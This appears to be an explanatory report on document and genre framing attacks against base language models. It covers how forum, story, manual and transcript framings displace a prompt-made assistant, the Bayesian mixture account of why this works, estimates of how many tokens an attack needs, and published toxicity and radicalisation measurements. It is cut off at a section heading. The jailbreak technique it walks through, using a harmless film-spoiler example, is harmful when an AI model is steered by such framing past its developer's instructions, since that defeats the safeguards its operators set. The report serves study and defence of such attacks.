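# Document and genre framing attacks on base language models

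## What is a base model, and what does it mean to frame a prompt as a document?

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a piece of text continues. It has not been further trained to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse requests, so its output depends heavily on what kind of document the input resembles. Given the opening of a news report, it tends to continue the report. In a document or genre framing attack, the attacker exploits this by writing a prompt that reads like a forum thread, a story, a manual or some other text in which the wanted material would ordinarily appear, and the model continues it. Sometimes a developer has already set up a careful assistant with text earlier in the same prompt, and the attacker then has to make the model continue a different kind of document.

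### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) so that it assigns higher probability to text from the training corpus. To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. This loop does not distinguish questions from answers, or words a person typed from words the model produced.

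The corpus is a mixture of genres. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe a fairly typical one from the AI company Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Of its 400 billion tokens, 220 billion came from filtered web pages and 128 billion from internet books, and the remainder included Python code, Wikipedia, legal and patent documents, technical chat logs and film scripts. A model has to tell a patent from a film script to predict either well. It also has to track who is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the rest of a web forum discussion means simulating the participants, with their goals and writing styles. They call these simulated characters personas; in this report, persona means the character whose words the model is currently producing.

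A bare request gives a base model very little information about what text should follow. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the base model GPT-3 received a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Han (2023) plausibly suggests in *In-Context Alignment* that this happens because web pages often list a question among related questions without an answer, and GPT-3's output is quite a good continuation of such a page.

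A chat model is a base model that has been trained further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first collected written demonstrations of the desired behaviour and trained the model to imitate them. It then collected people's rankings of the model's outputs and trained on those too. Both stages change the model's weights. When prompted to explain something to a six-year-old, the tuned model gave an explanation.

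### An assistant made out of text

A developer can also turn a base model into an assistant without tuning its weights, by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues describe this as conditioning in the probabilistic sense, because the model still predicts text and the prompt makes helpful text probable. Two published examples show how little is needed to build such a prompt-made assistant.

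Anthropic's 2021 prompt consists of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had built any evaluations, and the account jareddk posted it on GitHub. It opens with a short description of dialogues between people and an AI that "tries to be helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The conversations follow, separated by lines of dashes, with each speaker's words labelled "Human:" or "Assistant:". The topics are domestic and mild, such as salt in pasta water, a physics abstract, nested Python dictionaries and a friend's parenting. When asked about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant first suggests looking it up, then offers what it remembers and asks the person to check. None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.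 Askell and colleagues nevertheless observed that models given this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, and they attributed this to the "personality" the prompt conveyed.

A new user's message goes at the end of this text under the "Human:" label, and the model writes what follows "Assistant:". After a complete reply, the transcript would naturally continue with another "Human:" label, so the software stops the model when that string appears. Otherwise the model would go on to write the user's part. Askell and colleagues ran into this while measuring toxicity. Their models tended to follow a completed answer with an invented human saying thanks, and these additions lowered the average toxicity score by more than the assistant prompt itself did. The team had to block the label and the divider to get a clean measurement.

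Two years later, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much shorter prompt called URIAL. It has written instructions, adapted from those of an existing chat model, and three sample requests with answers, totalling 1,011 tokens or 671 words. Headings in the style of a plain-text web document mark each query and each answer. The researchers rewrote the answers in a consistent style, with a friendly opening that restates the question, a numbered list where one fits, and a closing summary. One sample concerns renewable energy and another asks how a detective can question a suspect lawfully. The third demonstrates refusing, which the model had to infer from the 2021 prompt. In it, a user wants to hurt a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests better options.

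On a test set made by URIAL's developers, with scores from 1 to 5, URIAL raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gap on MT-Bench, an established test in which each task has a follow-up question and a model grades the answers out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with URIAL scored 6.40, against 8.74 for the tuned version. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, and Zhao and colleagues' favoured explanation is that URIAL's samples contain none.

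Their ablations, which remove or alter one part of the prompt at a time, are more useful here. Removing URIAL's written rules made no clear difference to the scores. The improvement came from the samples, mostly from their answers. For one base model, Mistral 7B, the first-question score was 6.52 with no samples, 6.99 with all three, 6.94 with only their answers, and 5.90 with only their questions. The drop with only questions fits the moon-landing case well, since an answer is less likely to follow a page of unanswered questions.

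With URIAL's decoding settings (always take the most probable token, and penalise repetition), a base model with no examples in its prompt already answered a fair number of questions adequately. A base model may continue a bare question with a list of further requests, as GPT-3 did, but not every base model does this every time.

### Frame and genre

A genre is a recognisable kind of document with typical content and style, such as a forum thread or a manual. A frame is the set of cues in a particular prompt that indicate what kind of document it is, who is writing and for whom. These cues can include titles, usernames, dates, section headings, speaker labels and tone. Prompts in the same genre can lead to different continuations if their frames differ. For example, a question about how a film ends is much more likely to be answered on a forum for people who have already seen the film than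 on a film forum with a strict no-spoilers rule.

The framing of a prompt affects a model's accuracy as well as its manner. Askell and colleagues tested their models on Lambada, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and found that formatting details changed the scores far more than adding or removing the 4,600-word assistant prompt.

Suppose a cinema chain builds an assistant from a base model and instructs it to discuss films but never reveal an ending. Someone wants to know how a certain thriller ends. The table shows this request framed as a document in four genres. The continuations are what such documents usually contain, not measured results.

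| Genre | What the prompt looks like | Continuation it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Chat turn | The cinema's instructions, then a customer's question, then the label that opens the assistant's reply | A polite refusal, perhaps with an offer to describe the premise |
| Forum reply | A thread about the film's confusing last scene, a post asking what happened, then another member's username and the time of posting | A casual, opinionated account of the ending, possibly after a spoiler warning |
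| Scene in a story | Two friends walk home from the cinema, a third who missed the film asks about it, and one of them begins to speak | Dialogue that may give the ending away, tease, or change the subject, as suits the story |
| Manual entry | A handbook for ushers listing each film's running time and age rating, with a heading for the closing scene so that staff know when to raise the lights | A short, impersonal description of the final scene |

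The information requested is the same in all four rows, but only the persona in the chat turn has instructions not to reveal the ending. The forum member, the friend and the handbook's compiler have no such instructions, so a continuation that reveals the ending is just what comes next in that kind of text and doesn't override a refusal.

The genre also affects how accurate the answer is likely to be. The usher's handbook should give a correct and specific answer, whereas a story only needs an ending that fits the story, which the model may well invent. An attack can therefore get the model to depart from its instructions without revealing the film's actual ending.

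### What framing is not

Several other techniques change a model's behaviour in ways that look similar from outside, and experiments often combine them.

An attacker can keep the chat format and add *harmful demonstrations*, which are sample exchanges in which the assistant reveals one ending after another. The document is still a chat transcript, but the assistant in it behaves differently. Han's experiment suggests how directly a base model's output can follow such examples. His system retrieved an average of about nine stored requests similar to the user's, with ChatGPT's answers, and placed them in a base model's prompt. When a user asked for a brutal, sweary roast, the top five matches included two requests that ChatGPT had refused and three that it had answered normally. Across repeated samples, the model sometimes declined and sometimes swore at the user. Han conjectures that the mix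 of refusals and answers in the demonstrations caused the mixed output, though he did not test this separately.

The boundary between demonstrations and framing is blurry, because demonstrations also supply style, and style is part of the frame. Zhao and colleagues paired URIAL's questions with wrong answers. Mistral 7B scored 6.24 when the wrong answers came from the same category of task, and so at least looked right, but 4.13 when they came from unrelated categories. To isolate framing, an experimenter has to hold the sample behaviour fixed and vary the document around it.

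Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the change persists in every later conversation, whereas a frame affects the model only while its text is in the context. Askell and colleagues explain that prompting with a context C yields P(X|C), the distribution of text X given C, while fine-tuning on C shifts P(X) itself. Given the numbers from 1 to 63 as context, a model will assign a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not assign 64 a high probability at the start of a new document, although it will continue the count if someone starts the sequence.

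A developer can also train a prompt's effect into a model's weights. The same researchers did this with a method they call context distillation, which trains a model to match, without the prompt, the predictions the original model makes with it. On many of their evaluations, the distilled assistant did about as well as the prompted one. It is not a prompt-made assistant in the sense used here, because its character does not depend on text in the context.

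In indirect prompt injection, someone plants a command in a web page, email or file that an assistant may read while it works, such as an order to tell the customer how the thriller ends. The attack relies on the model following instructions without checking where they came from. A frame, by contrast, need not contain any instruction. The usher's handbook, for example, just has a heading with a space under it.

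### Two levels of access

What an attacker has to accomplish depends on how much of the context they control.

Anyone who downloads the weights of an openly released base model, or uses a service that returns raw completions, controls the whole context. They can leave out the assistant, so they don't have to persuade one. They can start the prompt with the first line of the usher's handbook and never mention a cinema, a customer or a rule about endings.

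An attacker who can write only in the user's turn is adding to a document the developer has already started. The developer's instructions and demonstrations come first, so with the 2021 prompt the attacker's text follows some 4,600 words of courteous conversation. The developer usually also supplies the text that comes after it, the label that opens the assistant's reply. To displace the assistant and get the handbook's kind of answer, the attacker must write text that influences the continuation more than the surrounding transcript does. It helps that the speaker labels in a prompt-made assistant are ordinary text, which a user can type too, whereas chat models use a template of fixed markers.

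Some services keep the developer's instructions in place but let the caller supply a prefill, the opening words of the model's reply. The caller then controls considerably more than the user's turn, but not the whole context.

Results from one level do not transfer to the other. If an experimenter gets the thriller's ending from a bare handbook page, that shows the model has information about the film and will write about it in that setting. To show that the cinema's instructions failed, the experimenter would have to get the ending through the cinema's chat window.

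## Why does a base model follow the document rather than the assistant it was given?

Suppose a user pastes the start of the ushers' handbook entry into the cinema's chat window. The developer's instructions and sample conversations suggest that a polite refusal comes next, but the half-finished entry suggests a description of the final scene. A base model has no built-in rule that ranks the developer's words above the user's. All of the text is evidence about what kind of document this is, and the continuation depends on which kind best fits the whole context. We can use basic probability theory to calculate which continuation is more likely.

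### A mixture of text sources

Think of the training corpus as the output of many sources, where a source is a kind of document together with a kind of writer. Ushers' handbooks are one source, film forums another, and transcripts of a courteous assistant a third. Nothing in the text states which source it came from, so the best possible prediction averages over them:

P(next token | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) · P(next token | s, context)

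The first factor is the probability that source s produced the context, and the second is the probability that s would continue with that token. Training rewards a model for approximating this average, whether or not the network contains anything like a list of sources.

Bayes' rule supplies the first factor. For a document D and an assistant transcript A, it gives the posterior odds, meaning the odds after taking the context into account:

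P(D | context) / P(A | context) = [P(D) / P(A)] × [P(context | D) / P(context | A)]

The first ratio on the right reflects how common the two sources are to begin with. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better D predicts the words in the context than A does. Because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of this ratio is a sum, and each token contributes

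ln P(token | D, earlier tokens) − ln P(token | A, earlier tokens).

One nat, the unit used here, multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A running time in minutes followed by an age rating is ordinary in a handbook and unusual in a customer's message, so it shifts the odds considerably toward a handbook. A word like "the" hardly changes them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the user pastes anything, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the text will continue as an assistant transcript rather than a handbook page. Each token of the pasted page adds 0.5 nats of evidence for the handbook, which multiplies the odds of a handbook by about 1.65. The probability that the text reveals the ending is 0.6 if it continues as a handbook and 0.01 if it continues as an assistant transcript. If w is the probability of a handbook, the overall probability of a revealed ending is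 0.6w + 0.01(1 − w).

| Frame tokens | Odds | Probability of the handbook | Chance that the ending comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the assistant | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 6.7 to 1 for the assistant | 13% | 8.6% |
| 14 | About even | 52% | 32% |
| 20 | 22 to 1 for the handbook | 96% | 57% |
| 30 | About 3,300 to 1 for the handbook | 99.97% | 60% |

The assistant's initial lead is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which 14 tokens at half a nat each are enough to cancel. Most of the change happens between the tenth and twentieth tokens, where the chance of a spoiler rises from about 9% to 57%. After that, more framing has almost no effect, because the handbook itself reveals the ending only 60% of the time. A much larger initial lead would not help the developer much, since even a lead of a million to one only moves the break-even point from 14 tokens to 28.

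### Why a long safety prompt need not protect

The long transcript in Anthropic's 2021 prompt is overwhelming evidence against a source that writes only handbooks, but it can't distinguish a plain assistant transcript from a document that quotes one and then moves on to something else. Such a document might be a staff manual that reprints model conversations before its film listings, or a file in which someone has saved unrelated texts one after another. The transcript's words are equally probable under either hypothesis, so their likelihood ratio is 1, however long the transcript is.

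Compound documents start at a disadvantage because they are rarer than plain transcripts and the switch has to come at this particular point. But the disadvantage grows slowly with length. If a compound document stops quoting after any given conversation with probability 1 in 20 (another invented figure), it gets through 14 conversations without a break 49% of the time. The whole 14-conversation prompt therefore lowers its log-probability by 0.7 nats, which fewer than two frame tokens offset.

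The same reasoning can work in the assistant's favour. Customers paste documents into chat windows, so a transcript can contain a handbook page just as a manual can contain a transcript. After the first few lines of the page, "a customer is pasting a handbook page" predicts the text nearly as well as "this is a handbook". The evidence from each token then falls towards zero, so a steady 0.5 nats per token is unrealistic for a long paste.

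The text immediately after the page therefore matters a great deal. In the cinema's chat window, the developer's software inserts the label "Assistant:" there. If that label is 20 times more likely in a transcript than in the middle of a handbook, it adds 3 nats of evidence for the assistant, enough to offset six frame tokens in the example. Someone who controls the whole context can leave the label out.

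### Two conditions for success

For any frame, the chance of the unwanted text is

w · q_D + (1 − w) · q_A

where q_D and q_A are its probabilities within the framed document and from the assistant. The developer has already made q_A small. A frame therefore succeeds only if it wins (w is close to 1) and the unwanted text is likely within it (q_D is high).

A story about a cinema chatbot can meet the first condition but fail the second. The user writes a scene in which a customer asks the chatbot how the thriller ends, and the model continues the scene. But polite chatbots in stories often behave as real ones would, so this one may decline. If it reveals the ending 2% of the time, the attack succeeds only 2% of the time, even if the story has completely displaced the original assistant. A frame can also fail the first condition because it is too short to establish itself, even if it would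 almost certainly produce the ending once established. In the worked example, a frame with a q_D of 0.95 but only two tokens gives about a 1.3% chance of revealing the ending, barely above the starting chance.

Counting failed attempts doesn't distinguish these two cases, but reading the outputs often does. A refusal in the voice of the cinema's assistant suggests that the model didn't follow the document frame. If the model instead writes a fluent handbook entry that gives the running time but omits the ending, that suggests it followed the frame and the entry was complete without the ending.

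Each new token joins the context, so the odds also change as the model writes its reply. An apology in the first few words is far more typical of the assistant than of the handbook, so it makes a full refusal much more likely. When the odds start out even, the formula therefore predicts some complete refusals and some complete handbook entries, with few replies in between. The mixed replies in Han's roast experiment may be an example of this split.

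### The formal model and its synthetic test

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known formal version of the mixture account. It offers an explanation of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. For example, when a prompt states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi in two sentences and then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

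In their setup, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the layout of a Wikipedia biography. A random process draws the concept, then generates the document from it with a hidden Markov model, which moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To predict such documents well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is the weighted average given above, with concepts in place of sources.

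Prompts do not look like training documents. A biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the evidence within each example with the error these jumps introduce. For each rival concept, they sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the example's tokens. This divergence is the average number of nats by which the right concept out-predicts the rival. If the total for every rival exceeds an error term for the unnatural start and the separator between examples, the model's top prediction converges on the best answer under the right concept as examples accumulate. When some rivals are too similar to the right concept to meet this condition, the remaining error still shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example.

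The proof assumes that the model matches the training distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept occurs in training, and that the prompt is possible under that concept. It also limits how much likelier a separator, such as a line break, can be under one concept than another. Frames depend on separators that are much likelier under one concept than another. For example, a username with a posting time separates forum posts and is also strong evidence that the text comes from a forum. In the formal condition, a separator more typical of the right concept than of its rivals reduces the error term, which helps someone building a frame.

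To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from an even mixture of five concepts. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind GPT-2 and its successors) and LSTMs (an older kind that reads one token at a time), then prompted them with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 ten-token examples and the smallest vocabulary, a four-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 16-layer transformer 85%, and an LSTM 96%.

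Xie and colleagues found that in-context learning failed when they trained a model on a single concept. It also failed when the training data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but in random order, without document-level structure. These two failures are good evidence that in-context learning can come from a model having to work out which source it is reading. The model also could not follow prompts from five concepts absent from training. On this evidence, a frame selects among kinds of text the model has already learned, which limits what an attacker can do with it. This limit may seldom matter for forums and manuals because real corpora are so varied, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might recombine familiar content and syntax into unfamiliar pairs.

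Two other results are harder for the theory to explain. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. The 16-layer transformer was also more accurate than the 12-layer one (85% against 81%), although the two predicted held-out text equally well. The theory refers only to the training distribution, so it cannot explain why two models that fit that distribution equally closely differ in accuracy.

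### How long does the prompt have to be?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of mixture to ask how much text an attacker needs. They score every sentence for some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and split the model's distribution into an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component supplies on average at least β nats of evidence for it. That component also has an expected score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever text comes before. Their first theorem shows that some prompt of length

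(1/β) · (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any small ε.

The leading term is the break-even point of the worked example. Counted in tokens instead of sentences, it is 14 when α is about 0.001 and β is 0.5, and an ε of 0.01 brings the total to about 26. The theorem's best-known consequence is that if training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt can still bring it back. This result depends on the model splitting into two components that stay β apart. The formula gives a sufficient length, so shorter prompts may also work.

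A second theorem covers a safety prompt placed ahead of the attacker's text. It adds a term proportional to the safety prompt's length to the length of text that suffices for an attack. This is compatible with the argument about quoted transcripts because the two results compare the assistant with different alternatives. Wolf and colleagues' ill-behaved component behaves badly after any opening, so a polite sentence can be evidence against it, and more polite sentences can be stronger evidence. A manual that quotes a polite transcript is perfectly polite until the quotation ends, so the transcript is not evidence against it. The theorem does not guarantee the developer any protection, because a shorter attack might also succeed.

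Nobody knows how to extract the true components from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on statements showing the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness, sampled text from the result, and fed that text to the original chat model a sentence at a time. The original model's predictions converged on those of the stand-in. Based on the fitted values, the break-even point was about three sentences, close to where the replies turned bad. A safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Along the way, the chat model produced some replies that showed the trait and others aimed at avoiding it, as one would expect if two sources were competing.

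They repeated the experiment on the Llama 2 base model, with no assistant in the prompt. Bad replies appeared after a single sentence. Most of the other replies were irrelevant to the trait, and few were good. Because there was no well-behaved persona to displace, this run shows how readily a base model takes up a behaviour but gives little evidence of how well an assistant created by a prompt would resist. The prompts in both runs were also samples of the bad behaviour, not documents in a particular genre, so they supplied both bad content and an invitation to continue it. A later controlled experiment separated the two.

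### Simulators and role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the same process less mathematically, in terms of characters. It deals mainly with base models that a prompt has turned into dialogue agents. The prompt can give only a brief sketch of a character, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. A user can therefore lead the agent into a part quite different from the one its designers intended, sometimes without meaning to.

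Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison to an actor is misleading in one respect, because an actor normally knows the part in advance. They suggest imagining a game of twenty questions in which the model "thinks of" an object and the human guesses. The model does not choose an object at the start. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the context is consistent with many characters, and each new line narrows the range. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) restates this as a distribution over possible characters, which is close to the mixture formula with characters in place of sources.

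Shanahan and colleagues also use the terms simulator and simulacra, which they took from an online essay published the previous year. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that samples tokens from it, and the simulacra are the characters that appear in the text. Similarly, a physics simulation can apply the same rules to a planet, a cloud or a thrown ball, depending on how the scene starts. The cinema's assistant is one of the simulacra, so text that changes the scene can remove it.

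Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no authentic voice of its own, and that the handbook's compiler is as much a simulated writer as the assistant was. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to treat the polite assistant as a mask and the spoiler as the words of the real model underneath. They do not claim that the network explicitly represents its characters. Their account describes the text the system produces, so it would hold even if nothing inside the network corresponded to a character.

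The role-play account is less useful than the mixture account for predicting whether a particular frame will succeed. It gives no reason to expect the change after 14 tokens rather than 1,400. It also fits some genres better than others. One can imagine the habits of the speakers in a forum thread or a story, but an usher's handbook has hardly any speaker, and its headings are a better guide to the next line than any guess about the compiler's personality.

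### Does a real model work this way?

The calculations above treat the model as an exact Bayesian reasoner, but Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that real models are not. To illustrate their test with a biased coin, suppose we show a model 50 tosses and record its probability of heads. The model then generates more tosses, and we add them to the context and record the probability again. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions an exact Bayesian reasoner's average probability of heads would not change.

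When the models generated 25 coin tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside the range more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly fell outside it even in the shorter runs. In the coin test, the largest GPT-3, a base model, did better than the chat-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest the tuning may be the reason.

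These small artificial tasks are designed so that order is irrelevant, but order matters a great deal in a document. Falck and colleagues also mention a possible cause of the drift that is fairly consistent with a mixture of sources: at each step, the model may have a small chance of leaving the task. A 1% chance per toss would produce at least one departure in 63% of 100-toss runs. A model would therefore fail the test just by giving some weight to the possibility that the list of tosses is about to turn into another kind of text. Still, the result does rule out taking the worked example's odds literally, and the order effects in Xie and colleagues' own experiment are further evidence against doing so.

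An approximate version of the account has better support. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve for how a model's predictions should improve with more examples if it updates by Bayes' rule. They trained small models on the same kind of synthetic data as Xie and colleagues and compared this curve with three others. All four fitted the complete results about equally well. When the researchers fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error, 0.049, against 0.062 for the next lowest. It also correctly recovered roughly equal prior weights for the five concepts.

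Arora and colleagues got this fit by estimating from the data how strongly each example counts, instead of fixing it at the value Bayes' rule would give. In the worked example, if a model gave each frame token half the weight Bayes' rule gives it, the odds would become even after 28 tokens instead of 14. The odds would still move in the same direction and pass through the same stages, but nobody could predict how long a frame must be to succeed without measuring it on that model.

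A more basic difficulty is that nobody observes the sources. Wolf and colleagues note that any language model's distribution can be written as a sum of components, so calling a model a mixture rules nothing out on its own. To get predictions from the claim, someone must specify the sources and estimate how each one continues. Wolf and colleagues do offer some indirect evidence from LLaMA models, where a simple classifier reading the network's internal state could tell good statements from bad ones with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. This shows that the network represents the difference, but it could do so without computing its output as a weighted sum of two separate predictions. Later work often assumes the mixture. For example, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) adopts Xie and colleagues' version as its first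 assumption.

In-context learning also has other explanations. Arora and colleagues list studies of small models that attribute it to something like gradient descent (the step-by-step error correction normally used in training) happening inside the network as it runs. Other studies they list find that the algorithm varies with the task, the model's size and the stage of training. Some of these explanations may describe how a network approximates the Bayesian average, so both they and the Bayesian explanation could be true.

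A simpler explanation for framing is that the model extends whatever pattern the most recent lines set up. This rival is harder to rule out because it also predicts that a base model will complete the handbook entry. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the entry identical and change only a title far above it, so that one version belongs to the ushers' handbook and the other to a spoiler-free press pack. If the model infers what kind of document it is continuing, the ending should appear much less often under the press pack title. If it only extends the recent lines, the title should make little difference.

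## Which genres draw harmful text from base models, and what has been measured?

A few published experiments put a source label, such as the name of a website, in front of otherwise identical input and measure how the continuation changes. This is close to changing only a document's title. Most other tests on base models change the genre and the content together.

Most of these studies also measure only harmful tone, meaning how a text treats people, as in abuse or propaganda. They don't measure harmful content, meaning the information a text provides, such as working instructions for something dangerous. Researchers usually score tone with a classifier for rude or hostile language, and dangerous instructions written politely could easily pass it.

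| Genre | Apparent writer and reader | Purpose and style | What usually comes next | Evidence from base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | Members writing to one another, often under usernames | To argue, joke or advise, informally | Another reply in the thread's tone | Samples from GPT-3, and tests of forum labels |
| Transcript | Labelled speakers taking turns | To record what each one said | The other speaker's answer, in character | Toxicity tests with a polite assistant |
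| Fiction | A narrator or character, for readers who know the events are invented | To tell a story, in almost any style | Speech or action that suits the scene | Indirect only; no direct test found |
| Manual | An expert, for someone who has to do the job | To get the job done, in impersonal steps | The next step, with quantities or settings | Tests of unfinished sentences; no test of the genre found |
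| Leaked document | An insider, for colleagues | To conduct internal business, candidly | Details that outsiders don't normally see | No test found |

"No test found" does not mean that none exists, since a small experiment on one of these genres would be easy to miss.

### Forum threads and lists of questions

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, examined whether extremists could use GPT-3 to produce propaganda. Their research centre had previously fine-tuned GPT-2 on the manifestos of mass shooters. The fine-tuning took 10 to 12 hours, and the resulting model wrote everything in the tone of a manifesto. With GPT-3 they used few-shot prompting, putting only a few samples in the prompt. The same unmodified model then produced forum threads, answers to questions or manifestos, depending on the samples.

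In the forum test, GPT-3 received part of a real thread from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that existed from 2011 to 2017. The model continued it with posts from several users who expressed different views within the same ideology. It also wrote opening posts for new threads on topics that suited the forum.

The question-and-answer test is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison. McGuffie and Newhouse first gave GPT-3 questions about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ruling cabal, without any sample answers. The answers were neutral and mostly factual. One question was whether the theory's anonymous source was really a military intelligence official, and the answer was that there was no evidence for this. They then put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view at the top of the prompt and repeated the questions. The answers became consistently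 conspiratorial and now described the source as a senior government insider. The exception was a follow-up question about a chemical that features in the theory, which still got a short, dictionary-style definition.

Both versions were lists of questions and answers, so the layout did not cause the shift. The three added pairs changed the apparent writer from a neutral reference author to a believer, and they also demonstrated the desired answers. The forum test changed even more variables at once, because its prompt was full of extremist posts. Neither test shows what a forum layout does when the content is neutral.

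McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid cherry-picking. They assessed the output against four features of radicalising material, such as whether it helps to create a strong group identity, but did not count how often a prompt worked or report any other quantitative measure. They also suggested a survey to find out whether readers would believe the text. Their samples are good evidence that GPT-3 could write such material with little effort from the user, but they can't show which format draws it most reliably.

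### How closely models match the tone of a prompt

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested prompts from ordinary web text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, split each one in half, and used the first half as a prompt. They scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted any text with a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

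Five models each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The first metric, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. The second, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Training text or label | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
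|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | English books | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 (small) | Web pages | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL | Label for general web links | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL-WIKI | Label for Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Even for non-toxic prompts, all five models had a toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts) near or above 0.5. If every prompt were equally risky, a probability of 0.5 would mean that about 2.7% of individual continuations were toxic. Some prompts are surely much riskier than others, which makes the true share higher.

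The label "non-toxic" can also mislead, because it describes only the first half of each sentence. Toxic sentences are rare online, so Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. Half of their full sentences were therefore toxic, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were, so at least 27,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts are the openings of toxic sentences. A base model that continues one of these with abuse may simply be predicting the sentence well.

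Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 from each of the five models. Those that were not themselves toxic tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a stock phrase. An opening quotation mark acts as a small frame because it indicates that the next words belong to another speaker, who may be much ruder than the writer of the article.

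*GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model of the same name, repeats the test on 10,000 of the prompts and compares the model's continuations with the original human ones. The model's text closely matched the toxicity of the prompt, while the human continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. This difference between model and human text partly reflects how the sentences were chosen, because a sentence with a mild opening could reach the upper toxicity bands only if its second half was toxic. The paper attributes the model's behaviour to excessive influence from the prompt, such as repeating its phrases. The result doesn't settle whether the model infers that a hostile person is writing or just extends the recent words.

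*Scaling Language Models* (2021) compares models of different sizes in DeepMind's Gopher family. Larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, though the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not increase with size. The larger models were evidently better at matching their prompts, rather than more hostile in general.

*GLM-130B* (2022) reports the same relationship between prompt and continuation in its own model and in GPT-3. Its developers scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with length. Absolute figures from these studies are therefore hard to compare, because continuations stop at 20 tokens in *RealToxicityPrompts* and at 100 in *GLaM*. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found the same general pattern in a qualitative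 analysis, where the kind of toxicity in a prompt, such as insults or sexually explicit language, often carried over into the output.

### Changing only the source label

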